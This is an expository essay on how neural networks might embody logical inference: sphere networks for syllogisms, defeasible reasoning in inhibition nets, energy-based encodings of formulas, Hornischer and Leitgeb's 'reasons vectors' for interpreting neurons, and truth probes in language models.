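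The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors developed a less restrictive version, the theory of conceptual spaces, whose dimensions are qualities such as hue, size or sweetness. He proposed that natural properties correspond to convex regions, which contain every point between any two of their points. If two shades are red, any shade between them should be red as well. The regions for "red or green" and "not a bird" usually aren't convex. The overlap of two convex regions is always convex, so the theory handles "and" better than "or" and "not".

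One way to produce convex regions is to choose a typical example of each concept and assign every point to the nearest example. But regions made this way never contain one another, so closeness to a typical example can't replace containment. If each point is assigned to either a typical bird or a typical penguin, no point that counts as a penguin also counts as a bird. To keep the penguin region inside the bird region, someone has to draw the boundary around birds first and then divide the inside.

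### Spheres that test syllogisms

Tiansi Dong, Mateja Jamnik and Pietro Liò, computer scientists at Cambridge, have built networks that reason by moving and resizing spheres. The networks work on syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion, each of the form "all X are Y", "no X are Y", "some X are Y" or "some X are not Y". "All X are Y" requires X's sphere to be inside Y's, and "no X are Y" requires the two spheres to be separate. "Some X are Y" requires only that they are not separate, and "some X are not Y" requires only that X's sphere is not inside Y's.

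The network tests an argument by looking for a counterexample. Take the argument that all penguins are birds and some birds fly, so some penguins fly. The network negates the conclusion and tries to arrange three spheres so that penguin is inside bird, bird meets flyer, and penguin and flyer are separate. The discs above are already arranged this way, so the argument is invalid. Now take the argument that some flyers are birds and no fish are birds, so some flyers are not fish. In a counterexample, the flyer sphere would be inside the fish sphere and meet the bird sphere, but the fish and bird spheres would be separate. No such arrangement exists, so the argument is valid.

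To find an arrangement, the network measures how badly each requirement fails and reduces the failure step by step. For containment, the measure is the distance between the centres plus the inner radius minus the outer radius, or zero if that is negative. Sometimes a sphere gets stuck behind another and has to go around it, or the search has to restart with a different sphere held still. Dong and his co-authors prove that one restart is enough. Without this proof, a failed search wouldn't rule out a counterexample.

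In *Neural Reasoning for Sure Through Constructing Explainable Models* (2025), Dong, Jamnik and Liò tested a network on all 256 types of syllogism, 24 of which they count as valid, in spaces of nine sizes from 2 to 3,000 dimensions. It got all 2,304 cases right. Valid arguments took an average of 17.7 seconds and invalid ones 3.5, since the network can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample. A version that uses ordinary Euclidean space, described in *Sphere Neural Networks for Rational Reasoning* (Dong, Jamnik and Liò, 2024), also correctly classified 1,200 syllogisms with between three and 12 terms. OpenAI's gpt-4o, a language model since overtaken by newer ones, scored between 89 and 96 per cent on these, depending on their length.

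The choice of spheres affects which arguments are valid. A sphere always has some volume, so "all Greeks are mortal" guarantees that some Greeks are mortal. That step is valid in Aristotle's logic but not in modern logic, because there might be no Greeks. Only 15 of the 24 types are valid in modern logic.

These networks meet the four conditions when they handle syllogisms. Their designers fixed what containment and separation mean, the same operations apply whatever the terms are, and the networks accept an argument because no arrangement of spheres represents a counterexample. If the search missed an arrangement that exists, the result would be a mistake. A defender of the classical view could correctly point out that the networks receive the statements as symbols and that a hand-written program decides which sphere to move next. But that program contains no list of valid syllogisms and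 no rule for deriving one statement from others.

### Concluding by settling

The discs represent only that some birds fly. They give a network no basis for predicting that an unfamiliar bird will fly, or for withdrawing that prediction after new input identifies the bird as a penguin. Logicians call such inferences defeasible or nonmonotonic, because new premises can overturn earlier conclusions.

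Christian Balkenius and Gärdenfors proposed in 1991 that networks make defeasible inferences by settling into stable states. In *How Logic Emerges from the Dynamics of Information*, Gärdenfors treats each premise or conclusion as a list of minimum activities, one for each unit. A network accepts a premise or conclusion when every unit reaches its minimum. Suppose four units stand for "has feathers", "bird", "flies" and "penguin". The list (1, 1, 0, 0) means "a bird with feathers", and a network in the state (1, 1, 1, 0) accepts it.

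This relation is asymmetric, as entailment is. The states that satisfy a list form a region, and the region for a more demanding list lies inside the region for a less demanding one. To combine two premises, Gärdenfors takes the larger number in each position. Any state that satisfies "A and B" therefore satisfies "A", whatever A and B are. He uses this to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, whose example needed a separate connection for every such inference. But taking the larger number also loses word order, so "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" would be represented identically if each word always had the same pattern. Gärdenfors acknowledges that Smolensky's tensor products handle asymmetric relations better.

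Drawing a conclusion takes three steps:

1. Turn on the units that the premise requires and stop them from falling below that level.
2. Update the units repeatedly until nothing changes.
3. Count as a conclusion anything that the settled state accepts.

Gärdenfors's example with four unlabelled units fits the penguin case. If "flies" has the same weights and threshold as before (0.8 from "bird", −0.9 from "penguin" and a threshold of 0.65), the premise (1, 1, 0, 0) turns it on. The network settles at (1, 1, 1, 0), which represents the conclusion that the animal flies. Adding "penguin" changes the premise to (1, 1, 0, 1). "Flies" now stays off, so that conclusion no longer follows.

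Many of the networks known to settle have symmetric connections, in which the weight from one unit to another is the same in both directions. That seems to bring back the problem with distance, because a connection strong enough for "penguin" to turn on "bird" might also let "bird" turn on "penguin". Giving the units different thresholds can prevent this. Suppose the connection has a weight of 0.7, the threshold for "bird" is 0.3 and the threshold for "penguin" is 0.9. Then "penguin" turns on "bird", but "bird" alone doesn't turn on "penguin". Given only "penguin", the network would classify the animal as a bird but not as something that flies.

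### Which laws hold?

A network could change its conclusions for no good reason and still be nonmonotonic, so logicians have proposed laws that sensible defeasible reasoning should obey. One law is that adding a conclusion to the premises it was drawn from should not change what follows from them. Logicians divide this law into Cut, which says that the addition should bring no new conclusions, and Cautious Monotony, which says that it should remove none.

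Networks that simply add up their inputs can break this pair of laws. In a counterexample adapted from Gärdenfors, "feathers" and "beak" strongly excite each other, "feathers" excites "flies", "beak" excites "swims", and "flies" and "swims" inhibit each other. Given "feathers", the network turns on "flies" before "beak" can turn on "swims", and "flies" then keeps "swims" off. Given "beak", the opposite happens. In both cases the network ends up accepting feathers and a beak, but its conclusion depends on which unit came on first, which is a cause of the conclusion but not a reason for it.

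Balkenius and Gärdenfors simulated a different kind of network, in which excitation has less effect on a unit that is already very active and inhibition has less effect on one that is nearly off. As a result, one input can never completely block another. They found no violations, but simulations can't prove that there are none.

The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb proved stronger results for networks he calls inhibition nets. Their nodes are either on or off, their connections have no weights, and their inhibitory connections act on other connections rather than on nodes. *Nonmonotonic Reasoning by Inhibition Nets II* gives an example with four nodes that could stand for "bird", "flies", "has feathers" and "penguin". "Bird" excites both "flies" and "has feathers", while "penguin" blocks the connection from "bird" to "flies". So "bird" alone leads to the conclusion that the animal flies and has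 feathers, while "bird" and "penguin" together lead only to the conclusion that it has feathers.

Blocking a connection is different from inhibiting "flies" itself. If another node also supported "flies", perhaps one for having just seen the animal in the air, its support would remain in Leitgeb's net but would have to outweigh the −0.9 in the other network. Philosophers draw the same distinction between learning that a thermometer is broken, which removes the support for the temperature it shows, and reading a different temperature on a second thermometer.

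Leitgeb proves that a finite inhibition net without loops has exactly one stable state for each input and always reaches it, whatever state it starts in. Cut and Cautious Monotony follow from this. In a stable state, every active node is either part of the input or receives excitation through an unblocked connection. Adding one of these active nodes to the input therefore leaves the state stable, and since the enlarged input also has only one stable state, it must be this one. A net with loops may have no stable state. In one of Leitgeb's examples, two nodes keep turning on together and then off together for as long as the input lasts.

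| Law | Networks in Gärdenfors | Inhibition nets in Leitgeb |
|---|---|---|
| A premise is one of its own conclusions | True by definition | Proved for inputs that lead to a single stable state |
| Adding a conclusion to the premises makes no difference (Cut and Cautious Monotony) | Supported by simulations for one kind of network, false for some others | Proved for inputs that lead to a single stable state |
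| What follows from each of two premises follows from "one or the other" (Or) | False for some networks | Proved for a restricted class |
| New premises never remove a conclusion | False | Proved only where nothing inhibits |

The last law should fail, since otherwise a network that concludes that birds fly would also have to conclude that penguins fly. The failure of Or is a defect. Suppose "mammal" inhibits "lives in the sea", while "whale" and "seal" each excite it more strongly. Gärdenfors's network concludes that a mammal that is a whale lives in the sea, and likewise for a seal. But to represent "one or the other", Gärdenfors takes the smaller number in each position, which leaves only "mammal", the part the two premises share. The network therefore fails to conclude that an animal known to be a whale or a seal lives in the sea.

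Leitgeb also matches classes of inhibition nets with five systems of rules that Sarit Kraus, Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor published in 1990. For each system, he shows that the rules hold in every net of the matching class, and that any law that holds in all those nets follows from the rules. No net needs a node that represents a rule. Cut holds in them because of how they settle. Carroll's Tortoise would likewise need some disposition to draw conclusions, however many premises it accepted.

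A network can obey such laws without having a rationale for a particular conclusion. Gärdenfors compares his account with a view described by the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, on which these processes are only "activated associations which mimic inference". That view is too pessimistic about the penguin example, because the units have a fixed interpretation and cutting the inhibitory connection would make the network conclude that penguins fly, which would be right if they were like most birds.

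Nothing in the network corresponds to the general principle that specific information outweighs general information. "Penguin" turns off "flies" because someone chose a weight of −0.9. With a weight of −0.1, "flies" would receive 0.7 and stay on. Every other flightless bird also needs its own connection. So the network may embody the rationale for one exception without meeting the condition of generality for exceptions as a whole. The same is true of Leitgeb's version.

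### When does a network model a set of sentences?

Engineers who try to build logical knowledge into networks have used many different tests of success. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2022), in *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation*, offer a single definition. They map each state of the network to the situations in which what the state represents is true, then combine the situations for all the states that the network settles into or keeps returning to. The network is a model of a set of sentences if the combined set contains at least one situation and all the sentences are true in every situation in it.

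The simplest example uses the sentence "A and B are both true, or both false". The network has two units, one for A and one for B. Each unit's total starts at 2, drops by 1 if that unit is on, and drops by 1.5 if the other unit is on. The unit is on at the next step if its total is zero or more. From (0, 0), with both units off, both totals are 2, so the network goes to (1, 1). Both totals are then −0.5, so it goes back to (0, 0). From (1, 0) or (0, 1), it goes to (1, 1) and joins the same cycle.

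The network never settles, so on Gärdenfors's or Leitgeb's account it reaches no conclusion. But the sentence is true in both states the network alternates between. Odense and d'Avila Garcez compare such cycles with the way people see the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to point first one way and then the other.

A stricter notion, semantic encoding, also requires that the network's situations support only what the sentences entail. A network that always settled at (1, 1) would be a model of the same sentence, but it would also support the conclusion that A is true, which the sentence doesn't entail. The network that alternates doesn't have this fault.

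The definition's value depends on the mapping. Odense and d'Avila Garcez point out that if the mapping is unrestricted, a network with just one stable state can encode any consistent set of sentences, because an engineer can map that state to every situation in which the sentences are true. This is Putnam's problem about the stone, except that fixing the interpretation in advance doesn't solve it here. The stone would fail its next sum if its labels stayed the same, but the network has no other stable state that could show the interpretation to be wrong. The conditions of generality and causal role do rule out this case, because no part of the network corresponds to any step from premise to conclusion.

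Even with a sensible mapping, a semantic encoding can be a lookup table. Odense and d'Avila Garcez show how to describe ordinary classification in their framework by writing one sentence for each training example, such as "picture 12 is a cat". A network that had memorised every picture would encode those sentences perfectly. The definition specifies precisely when a network conforms to a set of sentences, but not what makes it conform.

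### Falsehoods on higher ground

Another kind of geometry gives every state of a network a height, called its energy, and the network moves towards states of lower energy. Tran, Mota and d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI*, prove that any formula of propositional logic has a matching network whose lowest-energy states are those that make the formula true. They use restricted Boltzmann machines, which have a layer of hidden units and a layer of visible units, here one for each variable.

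Their method rewrites a formula as a list of alternatives, no two of which can be true together, and gives each alternative a hidden unit. For "if penguin, then bird", the alternatives are "not penguin" and "penguin and bird". With p for penguin, b for bird, and g and h for the hidden units, the energy is

E = −g(0.5 − p) − h(p + b − 1.5)

Each hidden unit turns on only if doing so lowers the energy. When p is 0, turning on g gives an energy of −0.5, whatever b is. When p and b are both 1, turning on h gives −0.5. When p is 1 and b is 0, neither hidden unit can lower the energy, which stays at 0. The one combination that makes the sentence false therefore has a higher energy than the other three.

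If someone fixes p at 1, the lowest energy is at b = 1, which is modus ponens. If they fix b at 0, the lowest energy is at p = 0, so the network also infers from something not being a bird that it isn't a penguin. Although the connections are symmetrical, the inference from penguin to bird doesn't run in reverse. If b is fixed at 1, both values of p have equally low energy, so the network correctly supports no conclusion about penguins.

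In a larger test, Tran and colleagues used a formula that is true when 20 variables are all true and at least one of ten others is. Only 1,023 of about a billion combinations of values satisfy it. The network, which turns units on and off with probabilities that favour low energy, found all of them after about 7.5 million samples, and every combination it accepted was correct. In a preliminary comparison with programs built for this kind of problem, the method could handle up to about 100 variables, far fewer than those programs can handle.

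Some formulas give the network a more general organisation than others. In the test, ten hidden units cover all 1,023 combinations. But Tran and colleagues also translate "z is true exactly when one of x and y is true and the other is false", which needs four hidden units, one for each combination that makes it true. Extending this pattern to "an odd number of these 20 variables are true" would take 524,288 hidden units, and the network would be a lookup table, like the lookup adder. An engineer could avoid this by adding variables for intermediate results, as the carrying adder does with its carries.

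The hidden units have the right kind of causal role. Removing h from the penguin network leaves only "not penguin" on low ground, which matches the remaining alternative. The network can also make errors, because it can stop at a combination that isn't the lowest.

### Designed and learned geometry

People designed the spheres, the inhibition nets and the energy functions to match logic. These designs prove that a network can embody logical relations without containing sentences, but they are not evidence that training produces such networks. Laakso and Cottrell studied geometry that came from training, but they compared similarities, not entailments. Comparing distances also can't show what a network would do if someone moved one of its patterns.

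Some systems combine learned and designed parts. Dong and colleagues chose the directions of their spheres' centres using lists of numbers that language models had learned for words. In about 90 per cent of cases, this shortened the time needed to arrange the spheres. But the reasoning still came from a procedure they designed, which set the boundaries that represent the logical relations.

Tran and colleagues also built known rules into a network and then trained it on data. It learned better than the systems they compared it with on five of seven data sets. But their theorem applies to the weights the translation produces, and training changes those weights, so someone has to check afterwards whether the network still follows the rules.

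Training can also change what a rule is about. Odense and d'Avila Garcez warn of reasoning shortcuts, in which a network satisfies the rules it was given but attaches them to the wrong concepts. Suppose an engineer builds in "if penguin, then bird" and trains the network on photographs where every penguin stands on snow. The "penguin" unit might come to detect snow. The network would still satisfy the rule and classify every training photograph correctly, but it would classify a polar bear on snow as a bird.

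In a network that nobody designed, even finding a suitable region is weak evidence that the network makes the corresponding distinction. With 1,000 units, a flat boundary can divide almost any 1,001 patterns into two groups, however someone chooses to group them, even at random. A researcher could therefore find a boundary that separates "true statements" or "statements about penguins" from the rest even if the network didn't distinguish them. The boundary is informative only if it also correctly sorts statements that weren't used to draw it. Researchers can apply this test to the arrangements they find in language models.

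## Can a neuron's activity count as a reason?

Black clouds are a reason to expect rain, and so is a forecast of rain. Someone with both reasons should be more confident than someone with only one. Some philosophers therefore compare reasons to physical forces, which add up and can oppose each other. Neurons in a neural network also add up their inputs. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, use this similarity to interpret the neurons of trained networks as reasons for and against propositions. Their method doesn't require a network to contain sentences, and it works on networks whose geometry nobody designed.

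### Reasons as lists of numbers

Hannes Leitgeb, who earlier proved results about inference in inhibition nets, presents the underlying theory in *The Additive Logic of Epistemic Reasons* (2026). The theory treats reasons as facts that count for a belief with some numerical strength. It assumes a finite number of possible situations, treats propositions as sets of these situations, and represents a reason by a vector with one number per situation. A positive number counts in favour of that situation being the actual one, and a negative number counts against it. Adding two vectors, number by number, combines the two reasons.

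A reason changes how probable each situation is. The update rule multiplies each situation's old probability by e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the reason's number for that situation, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new probability of A = (sum of eˣ × old probability, over the situations in A) ÷ (the same sum over all situations)

Here x is the reason's number for each situation. The strength of a reason for A compares the odds of A, the probability that A is true divided by the probability that it is false, before and after the update:

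strength = ½ × ln(new odds of A ÷ old odds of A)

Leitgeb derives these formulas from axioms, which leave only the scale of the numbers open.

Suppose A is true in the first two of four equally likely situations. The reason (1, 1, −1, −1) multiplies the first two probabilities by e and divides the other two by e. The odds of A rise from 1 to e², or about 7.4, so its probability rises from 50 to 88 per cent and the strength is exactly 1. The reason (2, 0, −1, −1) raises the odds to about 11.4, which gives a strength of 1.22. Its numbers for the first two situations also average 1, but e² + e⁰ is larger than e + e. A reason that concentrates its support on one situation is therefore stronger than one that spreads it evenly.

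Philosophers have found it hard to explain how several reasons combine. Nair's *“Adding Up” Reasons* approaches the problem through probabilistic work on how evidence confirms hypotheses. Keeling (2021), in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, argues that an additive model of reasons for action can accommodate cases in which one ought to act if at least one of two factors is present, or cases in which one ought to act only if both are, but not both.

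Leitgeb holds that his theory of reasons for belief avoids the problems others have found in adding up reasons. An example with two switches suggests how. A light is on when exactly one switch is up, and all four combinations of switch positions are equally likely.

| Switches | First is up | Second is up | Sum | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up, up | 1 | 1 | 2 | off |
| Up, down | 1 | −1 | 0 | on |
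| Down, up | −1 | 1 | 0 | on |
| Down, down | −1 | −1 | −2 | off |

Each reason alone supports "the light is on" with strength 0. The sum of their vectors supports it with strength −0.66, which lowers its probability from 50 to 21 per cent. The probability should fall, because the light is off when both switches are up. Adding the two strengths would have given 0, but adding the vectors lets two reasons have a joint effect that neither has alone.

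### From activations to reasons

To interpret a neuron, Hornischer and Leitgeb run the network on every situation in a sample and record the neuron's activation each time. The resulting list is the neuron's reasons vector.

The small network for deciding whether an animal flies illustrates this. The situations are a sparrow, a swallow, a penguin and a trout, all equally likely. The "bird" neuron has the vector (1, 1, 1, 0) and supports "it flies" with a strength of 0.19. The "penguin" neuron has the vector (0, 0, 1, 0) and a strength of −0.31. With weights of 0.8 and −0.9 on these neurons, the unit for "flies" receives totals of (0.8, 0.8, −0.1, 0), which support "it flies" with a strength of 0.42. The network has combined a reason to think the animal flies with a reason to think it doesn't, much as reasons should be combined according to the theory.

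Hornischer and Leitgeb interpret a group of neurons differently, by adding their vectors without weights. For "bird" and "penguin" the sum is (1, 1, 2, 0), which supports "it flies" with a strength of −0.22. Together, the two neurons therefore count against flying, even though the network uses them to classify all four animals correctly. The unweighted sum omits the negative weight on "penguin".

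### Relations that hold by construction

A neuron that supports A with strength 1 supports "not A" with strength −1. This follows from the definition of strength, because the odds of "not A" are the reciprocal of the odds of A, so their logarithms differ only in sign. The relation would hold even for a vector of random numbers, so it is not evidence that the network treats a proposition and its negation as opposites.

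Some incompatibilities hold for a similar reason. If every image in a sample shows exactly one digit, the probabilities of the ten digits add up to 1, so a neuron that supports one digit must count against at least one other.

The formula doesn't guarantee that a neuron that supports one proposition also supports what that proposition entails. A neuron that is active for animals that don't fly could support "it is a penguin" and count against "it is a bird", although the first proposition entails the second. Learning that an animal doesn't fly can reasonably have both effects, so this isn't a fault in the method.

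Hornischer and Leitgeb also offer a purely logical reading, on which a neuron represents the proposition true in exactly those situations where its activation is positive. On this reading, if a neuron that usually responds to 3s also responds to a badly written 8, the response doesn't count as an error, because the proposition it represents is true of both images. Measuring the neuron's strength for "the image shows a 3" avoids this problem, since the correct labels come from outside the network.

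The analyst still chooses the situations, and that choice can change the result even when the neuron stays the same. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 when a photograph contains snow and 0 when it doesn't. In a sample of two penguins on snow, a sparrow and a trout, it supports "penguin" with a strength of 0.5. Replacing the trout with a polar bear on snow lowers the strength to 0.19, and then replacing the sparrow with an Arctic fox on snow too lowers it to 0.

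*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) identifies consistency across samples as a basic problem for methods that assign concepts to neurons, and proposes measuring it with a form of resampling. Resampling can reveal that a result depends on a few unusual images, but resampling photographs that include no polar bears won't reveal that the neuron responds to snow.

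### Changing the answer to a digit

Hornischer and Leitgeb first tested their method on LeNet, a classic design for reading handwritten digits. Their version has two layers that detect local features, a hidden layer of 128 neurons, and an output neuron for each digit. It classified over 99 per cent of new images correctly. They sampled 1,024 of these images with their correct labels and treated them as equally likely situations.

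In one of their examples, a neuron supports "the image shows a 3" with a strength of 2.36. If a tenth of the images show a 3, a reason that strong raises the probability of a 3 from 10 to about 93 per cent. Strengths were fairly low in the early layers and higher in the later ones. Each output neuron strongly supported its own digit and counted against the others, as expected, since training rewards this. Images of the same digit also formed clusters in the hidden layer's activation space, but not in the first layer's.

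None of these measurements shows that a hidden neuron affects the answer. A neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero could have a very high strength for 3 without affecting the answer at all. Hornischer and Leitgeb therefore intervened on the hidden layer in two ways.

To turn the network away from a digit, they gave it images of that digit and selected the 20 hidden neurons that counted most strongly against the digit. They replaced each neuron's activation a with m − 3a, where m is the neuron's mean activation. For every digit except 1, this changed the network's answer every time.

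To make the network output a target digit, they used images of other digits, selected the 20 neurons that most strongly supported the target and replaced a with m − 5a. The network gave the target digit in about 60 per cent of cases, except for 3, 4 and 9.

Turning the network away from a digit is weak evidence, because nine of the ten possible answers count as successes. Drastic changes to any 20 of the 128 neurons might alter the answer, and the paper reports no comparison with neurons chosen at random. Turning the network towards a chosen digit is better evidence, because each image has nine possible targets and the network can give only one answer. If the choice of neurons had nothing to do with the target, the success rate would average at most about 11 per cent.

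The formula m − 5a doesn't always strengthen a reason, because it raises a neuron's activation only when that activation is below a sixth of the mean. Take a neuron that supports 3 and has a mean activation (m) of 1. If its activation (a) for an image of a 7 is 0, the formula raises it to 1. But if its activation is 0.5, the formula lowers it to −1.5, which ought to make the network less likely to answer 3.

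The interventions were also extreme. When Hornischer and Leitgeb pushed the network towards a digit, its output probabilities shifted by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of around 30. If the network was nearly certain of its original answer, this means that answer's probability fell to about one in ten trillion. Replacing 54 with 64 in a multiplication swaps one ordinary number for another, but these interventions may have put the network in states that no image would produce.

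Another problem is that strength depends on the scale of a neuron's activations. The hidden neurons in this network leave positive totals unchanged and turn negative ones into 0. Doubling everything such a neuron receives and halving its outgoing weights therefore changes none of the network's answers. But a reasons vector of (1, 1, 0, 0) becomes (2, 2, 0, 0), and the neuron's strength for A doubles from 0.5 to 1. So two networks that work in essentially the same way could have different lists of their 20 strongest neurons.

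### Positive and negative reviews

Hornischer and Leitgeb also applied their method to Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model small enough to run on a laptop. They looked at its residual stream, a list of 896 numbers that each of the model's 24 layers reads and updates, and treated each position in the list as a neuron. The situations were prompts containing 1,024 sentences from film reviews. A separate program scored the sentences, and they used the 25 most positive and the 25 most negative to define the two propositions.

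Here "positive" and "negative" are not negations of each other, because 974 sentences belong to neither set. A neuron could therefore support both, perhaps by responding to any strong opinion. Finding that neurons that support one mostly count against the other would be more informative than finding the same relation between A and "not A", which must hold in any network.

Hornischer and Leitgeb tested the intervention on 500 other sentences, of which the model classified 91.2 per cent correctly. To change a correct "positive" answer to "negative", they applied m − 5a to the five last-layer neurons that most strongly supported positivity, and set the five that counted most against it to their means. This worked in 97.9 per cent of cases, and the average probability of the original answer fell from 67.2 to 27.8 per cent. The corresponding change from "negative" to "positive", with m − 7a, worked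 in 98.6 per cent of cases, and the average probability of the original answer fell from 69.1 to 2.4 per cent.

Changing ten numbers out of 896 reversed nearly every answer, and the experimenters had fixed their interpretation before testing it on new sentences. But the neurons they chose may not be the ones most sensitive to sentiment. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 for one of the 25 positive sentences and 0 for the other 1,023. Its strength for positivity is about 3.4, higher than the 2.36 in the digit example, although its activation is 0 for 24 of the 25 positive sentences. The same effect, on a smaller scale, made (2, 0, −1, −1) stronger than (1, 1, −1, −1). The method may therefore favour neurons with very large activations, and changing those could disrupt the model whatever they represent. A fair comparison would change other neurons with activations of similar size.

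Hornischer and Leitgeb also asked the model 100 times whether it would recommend the film *Titanic*. On average, the wording of its answers became more positive when they increased the activity of the positivity neurons, and more negative when they increased that of the negativity neurons. In the sample they print, however, the "negative" answer is a vague remark about "varying interpretations and general sentiments", not a criticism of the film.

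Individual neurons may not be the best parts of a network to interpret. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), they often respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) explains that a network with more independent concepts than neurons can't give every concept a direction at right angles to all the others. Hornischer and Leitgeb's method allows for this, since one vector can support many propositions.

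Even so, a combination of neurons might give a clearer explanation than a single neuron. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds this in AlexNet, an image classifier, using combinations that correspond to the directions in which activation patterns vary most. But in language models, Arora, Wu and colleagues find in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that certain neurons need as little combining as features from sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to separate activation patterns into simpler parts. Those neurons are inside the layers, however, whereas Hornischer and Leitgeb studied the residual stream.

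### Training a network to have better reasons

Training can try to increase strength, since it is a number. Hornischer and Leitgeb added a penalty to LeNet's training that shrinks as each output neuron's strength for its own digit grows. The new network was 99.12 per cent accurate, against 99.11 per cent for a copy trained without the penalty. For every digit, interventions turned the new network towards the target digit in 60 to 80 per cent of cases, whereas six digits had been below 60 per cent before.

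Hornischer and Leitgeb also added noise designed to cause mistakes. It reduced the accuracy of both networks, but the new network was more accurate than the copy. At a noise level of 0.15, the new network got 78.6 per cent right and the copy 69.9 per cent. At 0.25, the figures were 44.6 and 27.1 per cent.

They suggest that a network with good reasons should be more robust, but another of their results counts against this. A different penalty pushed each output neuron's vector towards 1 for images of its own digit and −1 for all other images. Interventions then succeeded in well over 90 per cent of cases for every digit except 2, yet the network was no more robust than its copy. So the networks that responded best to interventions weren't the most resistant to noise. The first penalty may have helped simply by widening the gap between the outputs for right and wrong digits.

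In a test of fairness, networks used 2018 census data from Alabama to predict whether people earned more than $25,000 or $50,000. The new penalty measured the difference between men and women in the output neuron's strength for a high-income prediction. At the $25,000 threshold, it reduced this difference without making the predictions worse. At $50,000, the ordinary networks already showed no difference, and the penalised ones improved only on a separate measure called disparate impact.

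This use of strength has little to do with having good reasons. The proposition is that the network predicts a high income, not that the person has one. The network makes that prediction whenever its output is above 0, so the output neuron is bound to support it. The same would be true of a network that ignored the evidence and predicted at random.

### More than raising a probability?

A reason has positive strength for A exactly when updating on it raises the probability of A. *Nair on adding up reasons*, a blog post, gives an example where this doesn't seem to be enough. Learning that a coin is biased 60:40 towards heads raises the probability of heads from 50 to 60 per cent, a strength of about 0.2. But nobody should believe on that basis alone that the coin will land heads. The post concludes that the bias is a reason for the belief in one sense but not in another. *Outline of a Theory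 of Reasons* (Crupi and Iacona, 2022) proposes a different test, on which p is a reason for q if p is incompatible, in a suitably defined sense, with q being false.

Leitgeb can accept the coin example because his theory treats rational belief as a matter of probability. On this theory, a weak reason justifies only a small increase in confidence.

It is harder to say which fact about a neuron is the reason. *Where Reasons and Reasoning Come Apart* describes reasons as facts that count in favour of a response. For example, the fact that a child is drowning is a reason to jump in and save her. Black clouds are a reason to expect rain only when there are black clouds. But a reasons vector covers the whole sample, so a neuron that supports the digit 3 with a strength of 2.36 has that strength even when the image shows a 7 and the neuron is off.

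The obvious candidate for the reason is the fact that the neuron is active now, but strength doesn't measure how good a reason that fact is. Suppose the neuron's vector is (1, 1, 0, 0) and A is again true in the first two situations. Within this sample, anyone who learned that the neuron was active could be certain of A, but the update rule raises the probability of A only to 73 per cent. With the vector (2, 2, 0, 0), the rule would raise it to 88 per cent, although the neuron's activity would be no more reliable as a sign of A.

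Unlike strength, the interventions provide evidence that neurons associated with a conclusion help to produce it. That goes some way towards meeting the condition of causal role. But in these experiments the analyst interprets each neuron only by the answers it favours. A juror can know that testimony supports a guilty verdict without knowing what the witness saw. Similarly, a value of 2.36 in favour of 3 doesn't show what about the image makes 3 the right answer.

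An analyst could use the same method to look for such a consideration. They could label images by whether the digit contains a closed loop, find neurons that support "there is a loop", and increase those neurons' activity within its normal range. If the network uses loops as a reason, 0, 6, 8 and 9 should become more probable and 1 and 7 less so. That result would depend on how the network's weights connect one proposition with another, so it would not follow from the definition of strength.

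## Do trained language models arrange statements by their logical relations?

A language model's layers update a separate list of numbers, called activations, for each word or piece of a word. To represent a whole statement, researchers usually take the activations at the final full stop, because the model can have gathered information from all the earlier words by then. They train a probe, a simple classifier, on the activations for statements they know to be true or false. A linear probe finds a direction in activation space, called a truth direction, along which true statements lie further than false ones.

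Logic limits where statements should fall along a truth direction, although the direction itself isn't a logical relation. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" should fall on opposite sides, and "Paris is in France and Rome is in Spain" should fall on the false side because its second part is false. Researchers can use these limits to test whether a model arranges statements by logic or by something that tends to accompany truth, such as how often the words appear together.

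### A statement and its negation

In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues looked for a truth direction without labelling any statements as true or false. Their probe gives one probability, p⁺, to a statement and another, p⁻, to its negation. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, give the quantity that training reduces for each pair:

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

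The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second discourages the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 score 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.25.

The probe gives opposite values to a statement and its negation because it is trained to. A probe that gave 1 to an arbitrary member of each pair and 0 to the other would get the best possible score, 0, whichever member was true. So the opposite values are not evidence that the model itself treats the two statements as incompatible.

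Other researchers trained probes on labelled statements. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported high accuracy, but their data included no negated statements, such as "penguins cannot fly". Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, report that when they added negations, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when the probes' training included other negated statements.

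Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used simpler statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France". They took the difference between the average pattern for true statements and the average for false ones, and found that this direction also separated true from false statements on other topics and in other sentence structures. In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained why probes trained only on affirmative statements still failed on negated ones. They found two relevant directions, one along which true statements lie on the same side whether or not they contain "not", and another along which "not" reverses the sides.

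An example with invented numbers shows how this causes a probe to make errors. The first number in each pattern is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The second is 2 if the city is in the country named and −2 if it isn't, whether or not the statement contains "not". A probe trained on the first two statements below learns the direction (1, 2), because the difference between their patterns points in that direction.

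| Statement | Pattern | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 2) | 5 |
| Paris is in Australia | (−1, −2) | −5 |
| Paris is not in Australia | (1, −2) | −3 |
| Paris is not in France | (−1, 2) | 3 |

The probe gets both negated statements wrong. Training it on all four would give the direction (1, 0), which gets all of them right.

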